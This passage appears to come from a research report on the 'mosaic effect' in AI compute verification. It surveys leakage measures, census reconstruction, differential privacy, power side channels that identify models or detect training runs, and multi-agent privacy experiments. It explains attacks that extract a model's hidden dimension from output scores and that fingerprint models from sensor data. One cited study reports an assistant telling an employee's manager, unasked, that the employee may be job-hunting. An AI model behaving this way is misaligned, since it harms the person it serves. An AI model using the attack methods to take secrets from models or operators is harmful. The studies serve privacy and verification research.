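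These measures combine less neatly than mutual information. Kawamoto and colleagues give a small example that can be applied to an inspector who believes a site is 90% likely to be complying. She receives a report that is right 90% of the time. If it says "cheating", the two possibilities become equally likely, because an honest site with a wrong report and a cheating site with a right one each have a probability of 9%. She has no reason to change her guess, so her overall chance of guessing correctly stays at 90% and the min-entropy leakage is 0. A second independent report of the same quality also leaks 0 on its own. But if both reports say "cheating", the odds are nine to one against the site, and she should change her guess. With two reports, her chance of guessing correctly rises from 90% to 97.2%, a joint leakage of 0.11 bits.

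In this example the secret is the only unknown, and the reports are independent given its value. A mosaic therefore requires a second unknown when disclosure is measured by mutual information, but not when it is measured by changes in the observer's best guess. The first report alone provides 0.21 bits of mutual information because it changed the inspector's odds. But when the prior belief is strong enough, no single report can change the best guess, while several together can.

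Kawamoto and colleagues get an upper bound on the joint g-leakage by adding a correction to the sum of the separate g-leakages. The correction depends only on the observer's prior beliefs and the gain function. For exact guesses, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the secret's most and least likely values. If all values are equally likely, the correction is zero, and the sum of the separate leakages again bounds the joint leakage. In the inspector's case, the correction is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, nearly thirty times the true leakage. Kawamoto and colleagues get tighter bounds by discarding very improbable values and then allowing for the small error this introduces. All of these bounds require the readings to be independent given the secret. The readings in the coin example are not, and their joint leakage is 1 bit even though the separate leakages and the correction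 are all 0.

Américo, Alvim and McIver (2018), in *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*, prove a bound of a different shape under the same condition of independence. An extra observation can multiply the observer's expected gain by at most

Σ_y maxₓ P(y|x),

whatever the observer already believes or wants. To find this factor, take each possible reading, find the value of the secret that makes it most likely, and add up the resulting probabilities. For one of the inspector's reports it is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, or 0.85 bits, which is closer to the truth than 3.17.

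Issa and colleagues arrive at the same quantity by asking how much an observation could help the worst possible adversary. They assume that the system's designer does not know which fact the adversary wants to guess, and that it could be any discrete function of X, even a randomised one. Maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation could raise the chance of guessing any such fact, and they prove that it equals log₂ of the sum above. An observation with a maximal leakage of 3 bits therefore raises the chance of guessing any such fact by a factor of at most eight. The figure stays the same if the adversary may guess several times or choose a target after seeing the data.

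If two observations are independent given X, their joint maximal leakage is also at most the sum of their separate leakages, as a monitored party would want. This bound covers side information unknown to the designer, provided it is connected to the new reading only through X. The mutual-information bound requires the same condition and holds for the same reason, since both measure leakage about the whole record. The maximal-leakage guarantee is stronger because maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and applies to the chance of guessing each secret.

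Issa and colleagues show that adding independent random noise, the usual remedy, leaves maximal leakage infinite when X can be any real number, because an adversary might care about differences far larger than the noise. Physical limits on X can make the leakage finite. For example, if a meter can only read between 0 and 100 megawatts, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt gives a maximal leakage of about 5.4 bits per reading. A reading rounded to one of k values never leaks more than log₂ k bits.

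Ranking measures individually can mislead, because an observation that leaks less alone can leak more in combination, as Américo and colleagues show. Suppose a secret has three equally likely values, and an observer already has a perfect test for whether it is the first. A duplicate of this test, used alone, would let someone guess the secret correctly 67% of the time. A different test, for whether it is the third value, is wrong 10% of the time and alone allows only 60% correct guesses, so it looks safer. But adding the duplicate to the observer's existing test changes nothing, while adding the different test raises the chance of a correct guess from 67% to 93%. Américo and colleagues also prove that, for a given gain function, if one observation leaks no more than another under every prior belief an observer might hold, it also leaks no more when each is combined with the same independent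 observation. A ranking calculated for only one prior belief may not hold in combination.

### Rebuilding a database from its totals

In all of these examples, someone had to know the probabilities. Reconstruction attacks require much less knowledge, because the attacker treats published figures as equations and solves them.

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim analysed a database that holds one private bit for each of n people. A statistician answers questions of the form "how many people in this group have a 1?" and protects the data by making each answer wrong by up to E. An attacker who has the answers for every possible group can search for a list of n bits that fits them all to within E. At least one such list exists, since the true one fits. Some people may have a 1 in the attacker's list but a 0 in the true list. For this group, the true total is 0, and both the true total and the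 attacker's total are within E of the published answer, so the group contains at most 2E people. By the same argument, at most 2E people have a 0 in the attacker's list but a 1 in the true list. The attacker's list is therefore wrong for at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 of the bits right.

Nobody could ask about every group, since 1,000 people can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that an efficient program can recover nearly all of a database of n people from the totals for roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen groups, provided the errors are much smaller than the square root of n. To prevent this, a statistician with a million records would need to add errors of around a thousand to each answer or stop answering early. Each total reveals almost nothing about any one person, but the totals for many overlapping groups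 together determine nearly everyone's bit.

The US Census Bureau tested the idea on its own publications. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, which counted 308.7 million people. Many of the statistics were for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps. The Bureau kept individual records confidential but assumed that totals were safer. Its main protection was to swap some households' records between places before counting. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, many of them current or former Bureau staff, tried to recover the records from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables.

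One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. Three separate tables list the resident as White, as a man aged 25 to 29, and as not Hispanic. No table contains the full description, but anyone can assemble it by hand. For larger blocks, the team used a program to search for sets of complete records that would reproduce every published count. A second program calculated how much any two of these sets could differ. Where the answer was zero, only one set of records fitted the tables, and an attacker could confirm this without seeing the confidential file.

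The published tables allowed only one solution in 70% of inhabited blocks, which contained 97 million people. Nationally, at most 20.1% of the records could differ between solutions, and with ages grouped into 38 bands, they could differ only in race and ethnicity. An earlier version of the attack used 32 sets of tables and determined the records of 82.9 million people. Adding two more, both about race, raised that number by 14.3 million.

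The recovered records had no names, and they included the swaps. To attach names, the team matched the records with commercial databases that listed people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, then read off each person's race and ethnicity. They also ran the attack with accurate data from the census itself, to represent a better-informed attacker. For comparison, they repeated both versions with guesses based on the make-up of each block.

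| Source of the inferred race and ethnicity | Correct matches, commercial data | Correct matches, accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Always guessing the block's most common combination | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's make-up | 39.9% | 66.3% |

With commercial data the attack made 166 million matches, of which 68 million were correct, and guessing the most common combination did better. Critics had already objected that earlier versions of the attack did little better than guessing. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes a simulation by Ruggles and Van Riper, who assigned ages and sexes at random and assumed that 78% of people shared the majority race and ethnicity of their block. On average, 41% of the simulated records matched on all five attributes, compared with 45% for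 the Bureau.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities. However, only one reconstruction has been proven possible for blocks containing 97 million people. His objection has limited force for the remaining blocks, because their possible reconstructions are mostly alike. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) also reports that his own method gives results similar to the Bureau's once the method's mathematics is corrected. A later critique, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), still objects to randomness in the matching and to the way the Bureau confirmed its matches, but it also shows that a few of the tables and simple arithmetic are enough to reconstruct most blocks.

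The objection about guessing is correct about the national average, but a correct guess is a leak only if it depends on the person's own answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as White in the 2020 census, so anyone can guess a resident's race with high confidence, even if she never filled in the form. The attack should therefore be compared with guessing for people who differ from most of their neighbours. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, always guessing "White" is wrong only about the person whose answers the tables expose. Guessing the most common combination of race and ethnicity is always wrong for such people, while Abowd and colleagues report that the attack was right between 60.3% and 95.4% of the time for the vulnerable people in this group. In the fully reconstructed blocks, it correctly identified the race and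 ethnicity of 3.4 million of them with 95% accuracy.

The dispute shows why a match rate means little without a baseline, and why an average can hide the serious exposure of a few people. But the census result does not carry over to every kind of verification data. Census tables are exact counts from a single file, so each count gives an exact equation about the underlying records. A published breakdown of a company's chip-hours by purpose, site and month, taken from the register that Dean and Larsen propose, would have the same form, and an analyst could attack it in the same way. Power readings are related to the underlying jobs only through hardware and cooling, so their equations would be much less exact.

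### Differential privacy

Dinur and Nissim's result implies that someone who publishes many statistics about the same records must add noise, and that the noise must grow with the number of statistics. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, gives a way to work out how much. Take any two databases D and D′ that are the same except for one person's record. A method M of publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

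P(M(D) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in E).

With a small ε, the output looks almost the same whether or not a given person is in the data, so an observer can learn little about that person from it. For example, a statistician publishing a count of people can add random noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked curve with exponential tails) with scale 1/ε. Because one person changes the count by at most 1, this noise makes any output at most e^ε times as likely with the person in the data as without them.

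The parameter ε adds up across releases. Suppose two statistics about the same records have parameters ε₁ and ε₂ and use independent noise. The probability of a particular pair of outputs is then the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one person's record multiplies the first probability by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This bound holds even if the observer chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, and regardless of what else the observer knows, including everyone else's records. An observer who is 50% sure that someone's record has a certain value can become at most 52.5% sure after one release with an ε of 0.1. After a hundred such releases, the total ε is 10 and the limit is above 99.99%.

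That figure is a worst case. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan later showed that over many releases the total grows roughly with the square root of their number, if the statistician accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. For the hundred releases above and a chance of one in a million, the total is about 6.3. This is still a weak guarantee, but the simple sum can overstate the loss considerably.

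The Census Bureau built a differentially private system for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues report that it defeats the reconstruction attack and keeps the figures accurate enough for drawing voting districts. Other researchers dispute this, but *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* replies that some of them used faulty statistics that exaggerate the system's errors.

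Differential privacy guarantees add up for the same reason as the bounds based on X. They limit what the output reveals about the underlying records, and anything an observer infers follows from those records. But the guarantees depend on what counts as one record, and no choice is entirely satisfactory for an AI agreement. If a record is a single computing job, a training run of a thousand jobs is protected only at a thousand times ε, which may be almost no protection. If a record is an entire training run, the noise that hides whether the run took place also hides it from a verifier looking for undeclared runs. Neither choice protects facts about the laboratory as a whole, such as its total compute across many runs, because those depend on all of the records together.

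## Laboratory experiments on power traces, model outputs and combined fragments

Nobody appears to have published the probabilities needed to calculate leakage for a working AI data centre, but laboratory researchers have measured something close to them. They run known workloads, record what an observer would see, and count how often the observer identifies the workload correctly. The observer always starts with some knowledge, such as the type of chip or a list of candidate models, and each accuracy figure below depends heavily on it. Under an AI agreement, shipment records and declarations would supply this kind of knowledge.

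### Recognising a model from power and heat

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to identify transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from the power and temperature of the chip running them. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which relate the words of the input to one another. The observer is a customer who rents part of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, while a second customer uses another part. The cloud provider can keep their data and computing separate, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, and both customers can read them.

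The team first ran a small translation model on a laptop GPU. Power rose to about 6 watts while the model read a sentence and to 20 watts while it wrote the translation, because the model has to process everything it has already written to choose the next word. Plotted over time, the power looks like a staircase, with more steps for models with more layers. A simpler kind of network drew about 27.5 watts throughout, with no pattern that distinguished its layers.

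The main experiments used the Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip. The team made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, measuring the chip's power and temperature seven times a second while the model processed one input after another. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into known types, on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

The team first tested nine of its own transformers, with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 attention heads. The classifier always identified the number of heads correctly. A second step, which determined the number of layers, made errors only among the models with 16 heads, where it got three of 80 recordings wrong (96.25% accuracy). The team then tested eight published language models from four families. The classifier identified the correct family 89% of the time on average, compared with 50% for always guessing T5, the family that four of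 the eight models belong to. Once the family was known, the classifier told its members apart without error. For eight image models, family identification averaged 84.75%, compared with 37.5% for always guessing the largest family. Accuracy hardly fell when other programs ran on the same chip.

These are strong results for a sensor that takes seven readings a second, but the observer knew the chip, had a complete list of the models that might be running, and had labelled recordings of each one from the same type of chip. Choosing among eight equally likely models takes only 3 bits of information. A classifier of this kind can only output models it was trained on, so it could not identify a laboratory's unreleased model. It is also unclear whether the classifier detected the number of attention heads. The four T5 models also differ in size, so it may have recognised bigger models by their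 higher power.

In a verification regime, the verifier could use shipment records to learn which chip to buy to make its own labelled recordings. The list of candidate models could come from published models or from a declaration. Without the shipment records and the list, the power trace would be much harder to interpret. The largest models in the experiment had about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and each ran on a single chip. The experiment covered only inference, the use of a finished model, so the results do not show that anyone could identify a model while thousands of chips are training it.

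Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia before publishing. The company replied that customers should switch off these sensor readings for sensitive work.

### The rhythm of a training run

A verifier might find it easier to put a meter on a building's supply cable than to read sensors on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether such a meter could reveal a large training run.

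Training proceeds in iterations. In each one, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how the model's weights should change, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange their results, and power falls until the next batch begins. This cycle repeats about once a second, and its rate is called the iteration cadence. Because the chips work in step, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

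The cadence depends on how the laboratory sets up the run. A larger batch lengthens the cycle because each chip has more to process before it communicates. A larger model needs more operations for each word of data and has more results to exchange. The parallel layout, which is how engineers divide the model and the data among the chips, changes how much each chip computes and sends. Faster chips and network links shorten the cycle. The cadence also varies within a run because every chip waits for the slowest one. An overheated chip or a congested link can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

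The wandering makes detection harder, because a test for one fixed frequency soon stops picking it up. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from passive sonar. Their program divides a five-minute power trace into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for a frequency that stands out in piece after piece. The frequency may shift over time, but each shift lowers the score, so random peaks at unrelated frequencies do not score highly.

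They tested the program on simulated traces. Half simulated a site dominated by a large training run, and half simulated a site mostly answering users' requests. Both halves included four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short runs that adapt an existing model). They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the traces without a large run would trigger it.

| How far the cadence wanders (cycles per second) | Large runs detected by the new program | Large runs detected by a fixed-frequency test |
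|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 96% | – |

The rates assume that the operator does not try to hide the run. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three alarms a day at a compliant site unless the verifier combined evidence from many windows before acting.

A meter's sampling rate and averaging time matter more than its accuracy in watts. Detecting the cadence requires at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If a meter averages over a full second and the cycle lasts a second, every reading covers one complete rise and fall, so all the readings are about the same. The hourly figures on an electricity bill would not reveal the cadence, though they would still measure energy.

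The observer in this experiment knew the range in which the cadence would fall. She also knew what the site's power should look like when it was doing only its declared work, because she used such traces to set the threshold. A declaration that the site only serves users would supply part of that knowledge, but she would still need real recordings from sites known to be free of training, or a reliable way to imitate them.

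All the evidence is synthetic. The training traces come from a published mathematical model for studying power grid stability, and the team chose how much the inference traces fluctuate. They made these noisy to make the test hard, but they had no measurements from a real facility with many chips to compare the noise with. The program detects a regular cycle regardless of its cause, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it.

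Measurements on real chips confirm that training has a recognisable signature at close range. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe clamped to one chip's power cables took millions of readings a second and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. Another study reached 98.2% by reading the chip's own sensors once a second, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

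Detecting a run is the verifier's legitimate task, but the time between iterations may also reveal something about the model. None of these experiments tested this, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a site's chips together perform 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, and the meter shows one iteration every two seconds. Each iteration then takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The number of parameters times the number of tokens in a batch is therefore about 3.3 × 10¹⁸. That would fit a model of a trillion parameters with 3.3 million tokens per batch, or one of 100 billion parameters with 33 million.

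The cadence alone would not reveal even this product, because a small model on a few chips can have the same cadence as a large model on many. The shipment records give the number and type of chips, and anyone who also learned the batch size could then calculate the number of parameters.

### How added facts narrow a power reading

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) also studied how much computing a given amount of energy could power. They measured the energy used by individual operations on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip.

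The energy used per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit whole numbers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers. The number format accounted for most of the difference, a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied accounted for a factor of 1.9, and the place where the chip stored them for only 1.04. The chip's voltage, which rises with its clock speed, would probably add a factor of about 1.5, but the team could not control the clock and took this figure from general knowledge of such devices.

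A meter reading in joules is therefore a poor guide to the number of operations unless the verifier knows more about them. Kimpson and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as β, the largest amount of undeclared computing that a power reading cannot rule out, divided by the most computing the chip could do in that time in the declared number format. They assume that the verifier knows how many operations the operator declared and that those operations really ran. If the declared work takes up a fraction h of the chip's capacity, then

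β(h) = min[ h(r₁ − r₀)/c + ΔP/(cF), (1 − h)γ ].

Here r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energies per operation that the declared work might have needed, and c is the lowest energy per undeclared operation. ΔP is the uncertainty in the power the chip draws when it is not computing. F is the chip's top speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster it could run undeclared work in another format. The first expression in the brackets is the number of undeclared operations that the unexplained energy could have powered, and the second is the number that would fit into the remaining time.

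In the case the team examined, the declared work used 16-bit numbers, so r₁ is 2.19 picojoules and r₀ is 1.10. With c at 0.51 picojoules, ΔP at 41.2 watts, F at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and γ at 2, the two expressions are equal when h is about 0.42. Both then equal 1.16, the largest value β can take. This upper bound assumes that every unknown takes its least favourable value at once. Even a verifier who knows the number format and has a perfect meter cannot use it to exclude hidden work greater than everything the chip could have done in the declared format. In a direct test, the team found pairs of workloads that drew the same energy although one did extra work equal to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit for this verifier therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

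The team then gave the verifier further facts, one after another.

| What the verifier knows in addition to the power reading | Where the fact comes from | Largest β |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | A declaration that the verifier checks | 1.16 |
| Also the energy the declared work needs per operation | Running the same work on the verifier's own chips, with the operator's clock speed known | 0.34 |
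| Also that undeclared work would resemble a particular language-model workload | An assumption | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | An assumption | 0.059 |

The step from 1.16 to 0.34 is the most interesting one for the mosaic effect because it requires both a re-run of the declared work and the clock speed at which the operator ran it. If the verifier re-runs the work without knowing the clock speed, β stays at about 1, and the energy measured on the verifier's chips is of little use for estimating the energy used on the operator's. Adding a clock reading, which looks like a harmless technical detail, turns re-running from an almost useless check into one that removes about two-thirds of the uncertainty. The team did not calculate how much a clock reading would reduce the uncertainty without re-running. If one treats every value in the range as equally likely, which the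 team does not do, the reduction from 1.16 to 0.34 amounts to about 1.8 bits of information.

Verifiers do not yet have a reliable way to obtain the clock speed. In future, the chip could report it in a signed statement, the operator could agree to run the chip at a fixed speed, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up.

The 0.34 also depends on the chip type, because it assumes that energy use on the verifier's chips is within 0.05 picojoules of that on the operator's. The team repeated its measurements on three more A100s and found differences of 2% to 3%, which would give a β of 0.29 to 0.32. If the verifier had to use another manufacturer's chips, with an assumed gap of 0.2 picojoules, β would rise to about 0.54. A shipment register that names the exact chip model would therefore help here, as it did in the earlier calculation of training compute.

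The two lowest figures deserve less weight because they depend on assumptions about what an operator would want to hide and about the state of the chip, neither of which the operator would declare. The energy figures also come from a counter inside the chip, whereas a verifier would use an external meter that includes cooling and power-conversion losses. The team has no formula yet for a building with many chips.

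These results concern the verifier's uncertainty about hidden work, but a laboratory would worry about what it must disclose to reduce that uncertainty. To re-run the declared work, the verifier needs the code, the data it processed and the number of operations. The reference agreement described at the start would not require the laboratory to disclose even the number of operations. The power reading becomes precise only once the verifier has information more sensitive than the reading.

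### What a model's outputs reveal about its size

A verifier running evaluations may send a model thousands of questions, and the outputs can reveal the model's internal dimensions even if none of the questions are about them.

A language model represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension, a basic measure of its size. In the last step, the model multiplies these d numbers by a fixed table to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 entries. It then picks the next token from those with high scores. If an interface returns all the scores, each answer is a list of 100,000 numbers computed from only d numbers.

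For example, suppose a toy model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of three words. Its three scores cannot vary freely, because they all come from the same two numbers. One score might always equal the sum of the other two. Someone who collects a few lists of scores will notice that the same pattern holds in every list, and can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

In general, if V is the size of the vocabulary and an analyst collects n lists, she can arrange them in a table Q with V rows and n columns, where

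Q = W × H.

W is the model's fixed table, with V rows and d columns, and H contains the model's internal numbers for each of the n questions. Q can have at most d independent columns, however many questions she asks. She adds lists of scores until a new one is a combination of the earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is the hidden dimension. Real scores are rounded, so she would look for a sharp drop in the size of each new independent component.

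A single list does not reveal the hidden dimension. If d is 4,096, the first 4,096 lists show only that it is at least 4,096, and the next one shows that it is exactly 4,096. A safety test with 5,000 questions would supply enough lists as a by-product, although the evaluator's official result might be a single score.

The method was already in use by 2024, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, that work extracted embedding layers, which convert between words and a model's internal numbers, from models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT using only the public interface. The method requires the scores, or enough information to work them out. An interface that returns only the chosen text, or a sealed test that returns only a pass or a fail, gives an observer much less information. "Evaluation access" therefore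 covers arrangements that reveal very different amounts, and an agreement would need to specify exactly which outputs the evaluator receives.

In a common transformer design, the number of parameters is roughly 12 × L × d², where L is the number of layers and d is the hidden dimension. A model with 24 layers has about 300 million parameters if d is 1,024 and 4.8 billion if d is 4,096. *Energon* recovered the number of layers and attention heads from power and heat but not the hidden dimension, whereas output scores give the hidden dimension but not the number of layers. An observer with both kinds of data could estimate the size of a model that follows this design. Many recent models do not, because they activate only some of their parameters for each token.

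In the invented training run above, the cadence and shipment records gave the product of the parameter count and the number of tokens per batch. Dividing that product by a parameter estimate from this second route would also reveal the batch size, which is part of the training recipe. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the errors in the estimates compound, and nobody appears to have tried the whole chain on a real model.

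### Combining harmless answers

The power studies tested what an observer could learn from one type of reading, combined at most with what the observer already knew. Researchers who study the privacy of AI agents, programs in which a language model searches databases or uses other software to complete a task, have directly tested what combined fragments reveal. The secrets in their experiments are facts about people and companies, but unlike the power studies, these experiments start from fragments that are each insufficient on their own.

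*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) divides facts among several agents. One agent might hold the name for each customer number, another each customer's purchases, and a third the medical conditions in insurance claims. A questioner who asks all three can learn that John bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. The questioner can then infer that John probably suspects he has one, although no agent holds that information.

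The experiment used 119 scenarios with both sensitive and harmless conclusions. The questioner was an AI model, and the researchers gave it a correct plan listing which facts to request and how to combine them. This tested how much the answers would reveal to someone who already knew what to look for. The researchers counted how often the agents kept the questioner from learning any of the sensitive fact, and how often a harmless question still got a correct answer.

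| Model used for the answering agents | Each agent reasons about its own data | Each agent also guesses what the questioner knows and wants | Agents share their records and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% blocked, 68.9% answered | 88.8% blocked, 57.1% answered | 86.5% blocked, 70.2% answered |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% blocked, 65.9% answered | 96.6% blocked, 52.9% answered | 89.9% blocked, 69.7% answered |
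| GPT-5 | 70.5% blocked, 63.6% answered | 94.2% blocked, 61.6% answered | 88.0% blocked, 66.3% answered |

In the first column, each agent judged its own answer in isolation, and with two of the three models the questioner learned at least part of the secret in about two-thirds of cases. Each answer was truthful and harmless on its own. A laboratory that reviewed each verification measure separately would face a similar risk.

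When agents pooled their records of who had asked for what, they blocked far more sensitive conclusions than agents reasoning only about their own data, and with all three models they answered slightly more harmless questions. These agents also had a list of sensitive combinations, and any one of them could refuse on behalf of all, so the gains can't be attributed to pooling alone. A list of forbidden combinations and a record of the agent's own past questions sharply raised GPT-5's blocking rate, to 92.1%, but hardly helped Qwen3-32B, which blocked 29.8%, because the record is useful only to a model that can work out what the past questions reveal together.

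The plan probably made the questioner's task easier than a verifier's would be. The tables also shared exact customer numbers, so joining them required no judgement. Power readings and shipment records share only a site and a date, so an analyst has to connect them through uncertain facts about hardware. However, a verifier would know what kinds of data exist, because the agreement would list them.

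Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, tested agents without a hostile questioner. They built 1,000 cases in which an agent needs several sources to complete an ordinary request. In one illustration, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and an internet search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. Without being asked, it then tells the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for a new job.

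In each case, the conclusion had to be sensitive, and no single source could be enough to support it, but a combination of sources had to be. In practice, the researchers required two to five sources. They used language models and audits to check these conditions. Six AI models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases.

The 88.6% figure measures how readily a capable reader assembles a mosaic when one exists. The researchers put a mosaic in every case, so the figure does not estimate how common the problem is in real use, as they acknowledge. The study is still relevant to a verifier who does not intend to spy. Every source that contributed to the secret also contained something the agent needed for its task, so limiting its access to what the task required would not have helped. An inspector who compares meter readings with a shipment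 register to check a declaration would face the same difficulty, because the comparison may also reveal information she was not supposed to have.

The observer had the least help in a study of research agents, which search a company's private documents and the public web to answer a question. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) asked what someone, such as the operator of a search service, could learn from the web searches alone. They wrote 1,001 chains of questions in which the answer to one question is needed to search for the next. Most of the chains mix private and public sources.

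In their example, an agent working for a shop called Lee's Market searches the web twice for the growth in the shop's online traffic in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in a private document. The next question depends on that figure, so the agent searches the web for something else that involves 15%. An observer who reads the searches in order can guess that 15% answers the earlier question, even though the first two searches contain no figure and the third doesn't mention Lee's Market.

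The researchers gave the list of searches to another AI model and asked it to recover private facts. Across six research agents, it recovered at least part of one in 9.7% to 42.9% of tasks. When the researchers supplied the private questions, it got at least one answer exactly right in 5.7% to 21.8% of tasks. When it had to produce true statements without the questions, it succeeded in 2.3% to 14.6%. A verifier who already suspects a particular violation, or a rival who wants one particular number, would be closer to the case where the model had the questions.

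The observer's ability mattered too. Given one agent's searches from the same 100 tasks, the usual observer found a leak in 38.3% of tasks, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, found one in 52.0%. Part of the increase may come from marking, because each model also judged its own version of the attack, and the two agreed only moderately. Still, unlike mutual information, this kind of test measures only what one particular observer learned. A verifier would keep the records, so even if today's analysts score low, better analysts might later succeed on the same records.

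More searches did not always lead to more leakage. When the researchers trained a small agent only to answer correctly, its searches rose from 3.8 to 7.4 per task and its leakage from 34.0% to 51.8%. When they also penalised leaks during training, it made 5.1 searches per task, leaked in 6.5% of tasks, and still answered more questions correctly than the untrained agent. The share of its searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. The name often linked the other fragments, and without it most of them no longer identified anyone.

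The penalty had two parts. One measured whether a group of searches leaked something by itself, and the other measured how much it added to what earlier searches had leaked, a practical version of marginal leakage. An agent trained with only the first part leaked in 15.1% of tasks, more than twice the rate of an agent trained with both. This is the study's best evidence for a mosaic effect, since checking each group in isolation missed much of what the groups revealed in sequence. The headline leakage rates are weaker evidence because they are based on the whole list of searches, so a fact given away by a single search counts as much as one revealed only by combining several.

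Gurung and colleagues used three fictional companies, an observer who saw every search in order, and private facts selected by an AI model. They call this setting a stress test, but it suggests an experiment that could be applied to AI verification. Analysts would receive one measure from a real site, such as a meter trace, and estimate a secret the operator already knows, such as the training compute of a past run. They would then receive the shipment records, the staffing declaration and the evaluation results one at a time, revising their estimate after each. A second group, working only from public information, would show how much of the answer was available without the agreement.

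No published experiment appears to have tested how much a verifier would learn by combining several real measures from one laboratory. The hardware tests used single chips, the building-scale test used simulated power, and the tests of combining data used invented people and companies. These experiments do support the individual links in the argument, including the claim that facts about hardware make power readings more informative.

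## What outside analysts have reconstructed from public records

Analysts outside the AI companies already use public sources alone to estimate figures that the companies do not disclose. Their results suggest how much a verifier, or a rival, could learn without any agreement. The best known is Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of AI models and the size of the data centres that run them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch's list of more than 450 models to forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds in law. On the estimates available in April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two with more than 10²⁶, the threshold in the reference agreement.

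### Training compute from chips, scores and prices

If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from, an analyst can count the operations directly, at about six per parameter per token. Without those figures, the analyst can start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. The number of chips is often the easiest of the four to find, because companies tend to announce it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first 100,000 "H100-equivalents" at the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to 2 September 2024. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

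Suppose a laboratory used 100,000 H100s for a single training run, and an outsider estimates that the run lasted 30 to 90 days at 30% to 50% utilisation. (The run and both ranges are invented.) The total would be between 1.5 and 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a fivefold range, and most of the uncertainty comes from the running time.

Another method estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta's training methods had little time to improve between releases, so differences in the models' scores should mostly reflect differences in compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to these models and used it to predict how well OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should score, given ten times the compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored at least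 as well as predicted. An analyst who knows a model's scores but not its compute can use such a curve to estimate the compute. This works only if the model's developer used methods similar to Meta's, since better methods produce higher scores from the same compute.

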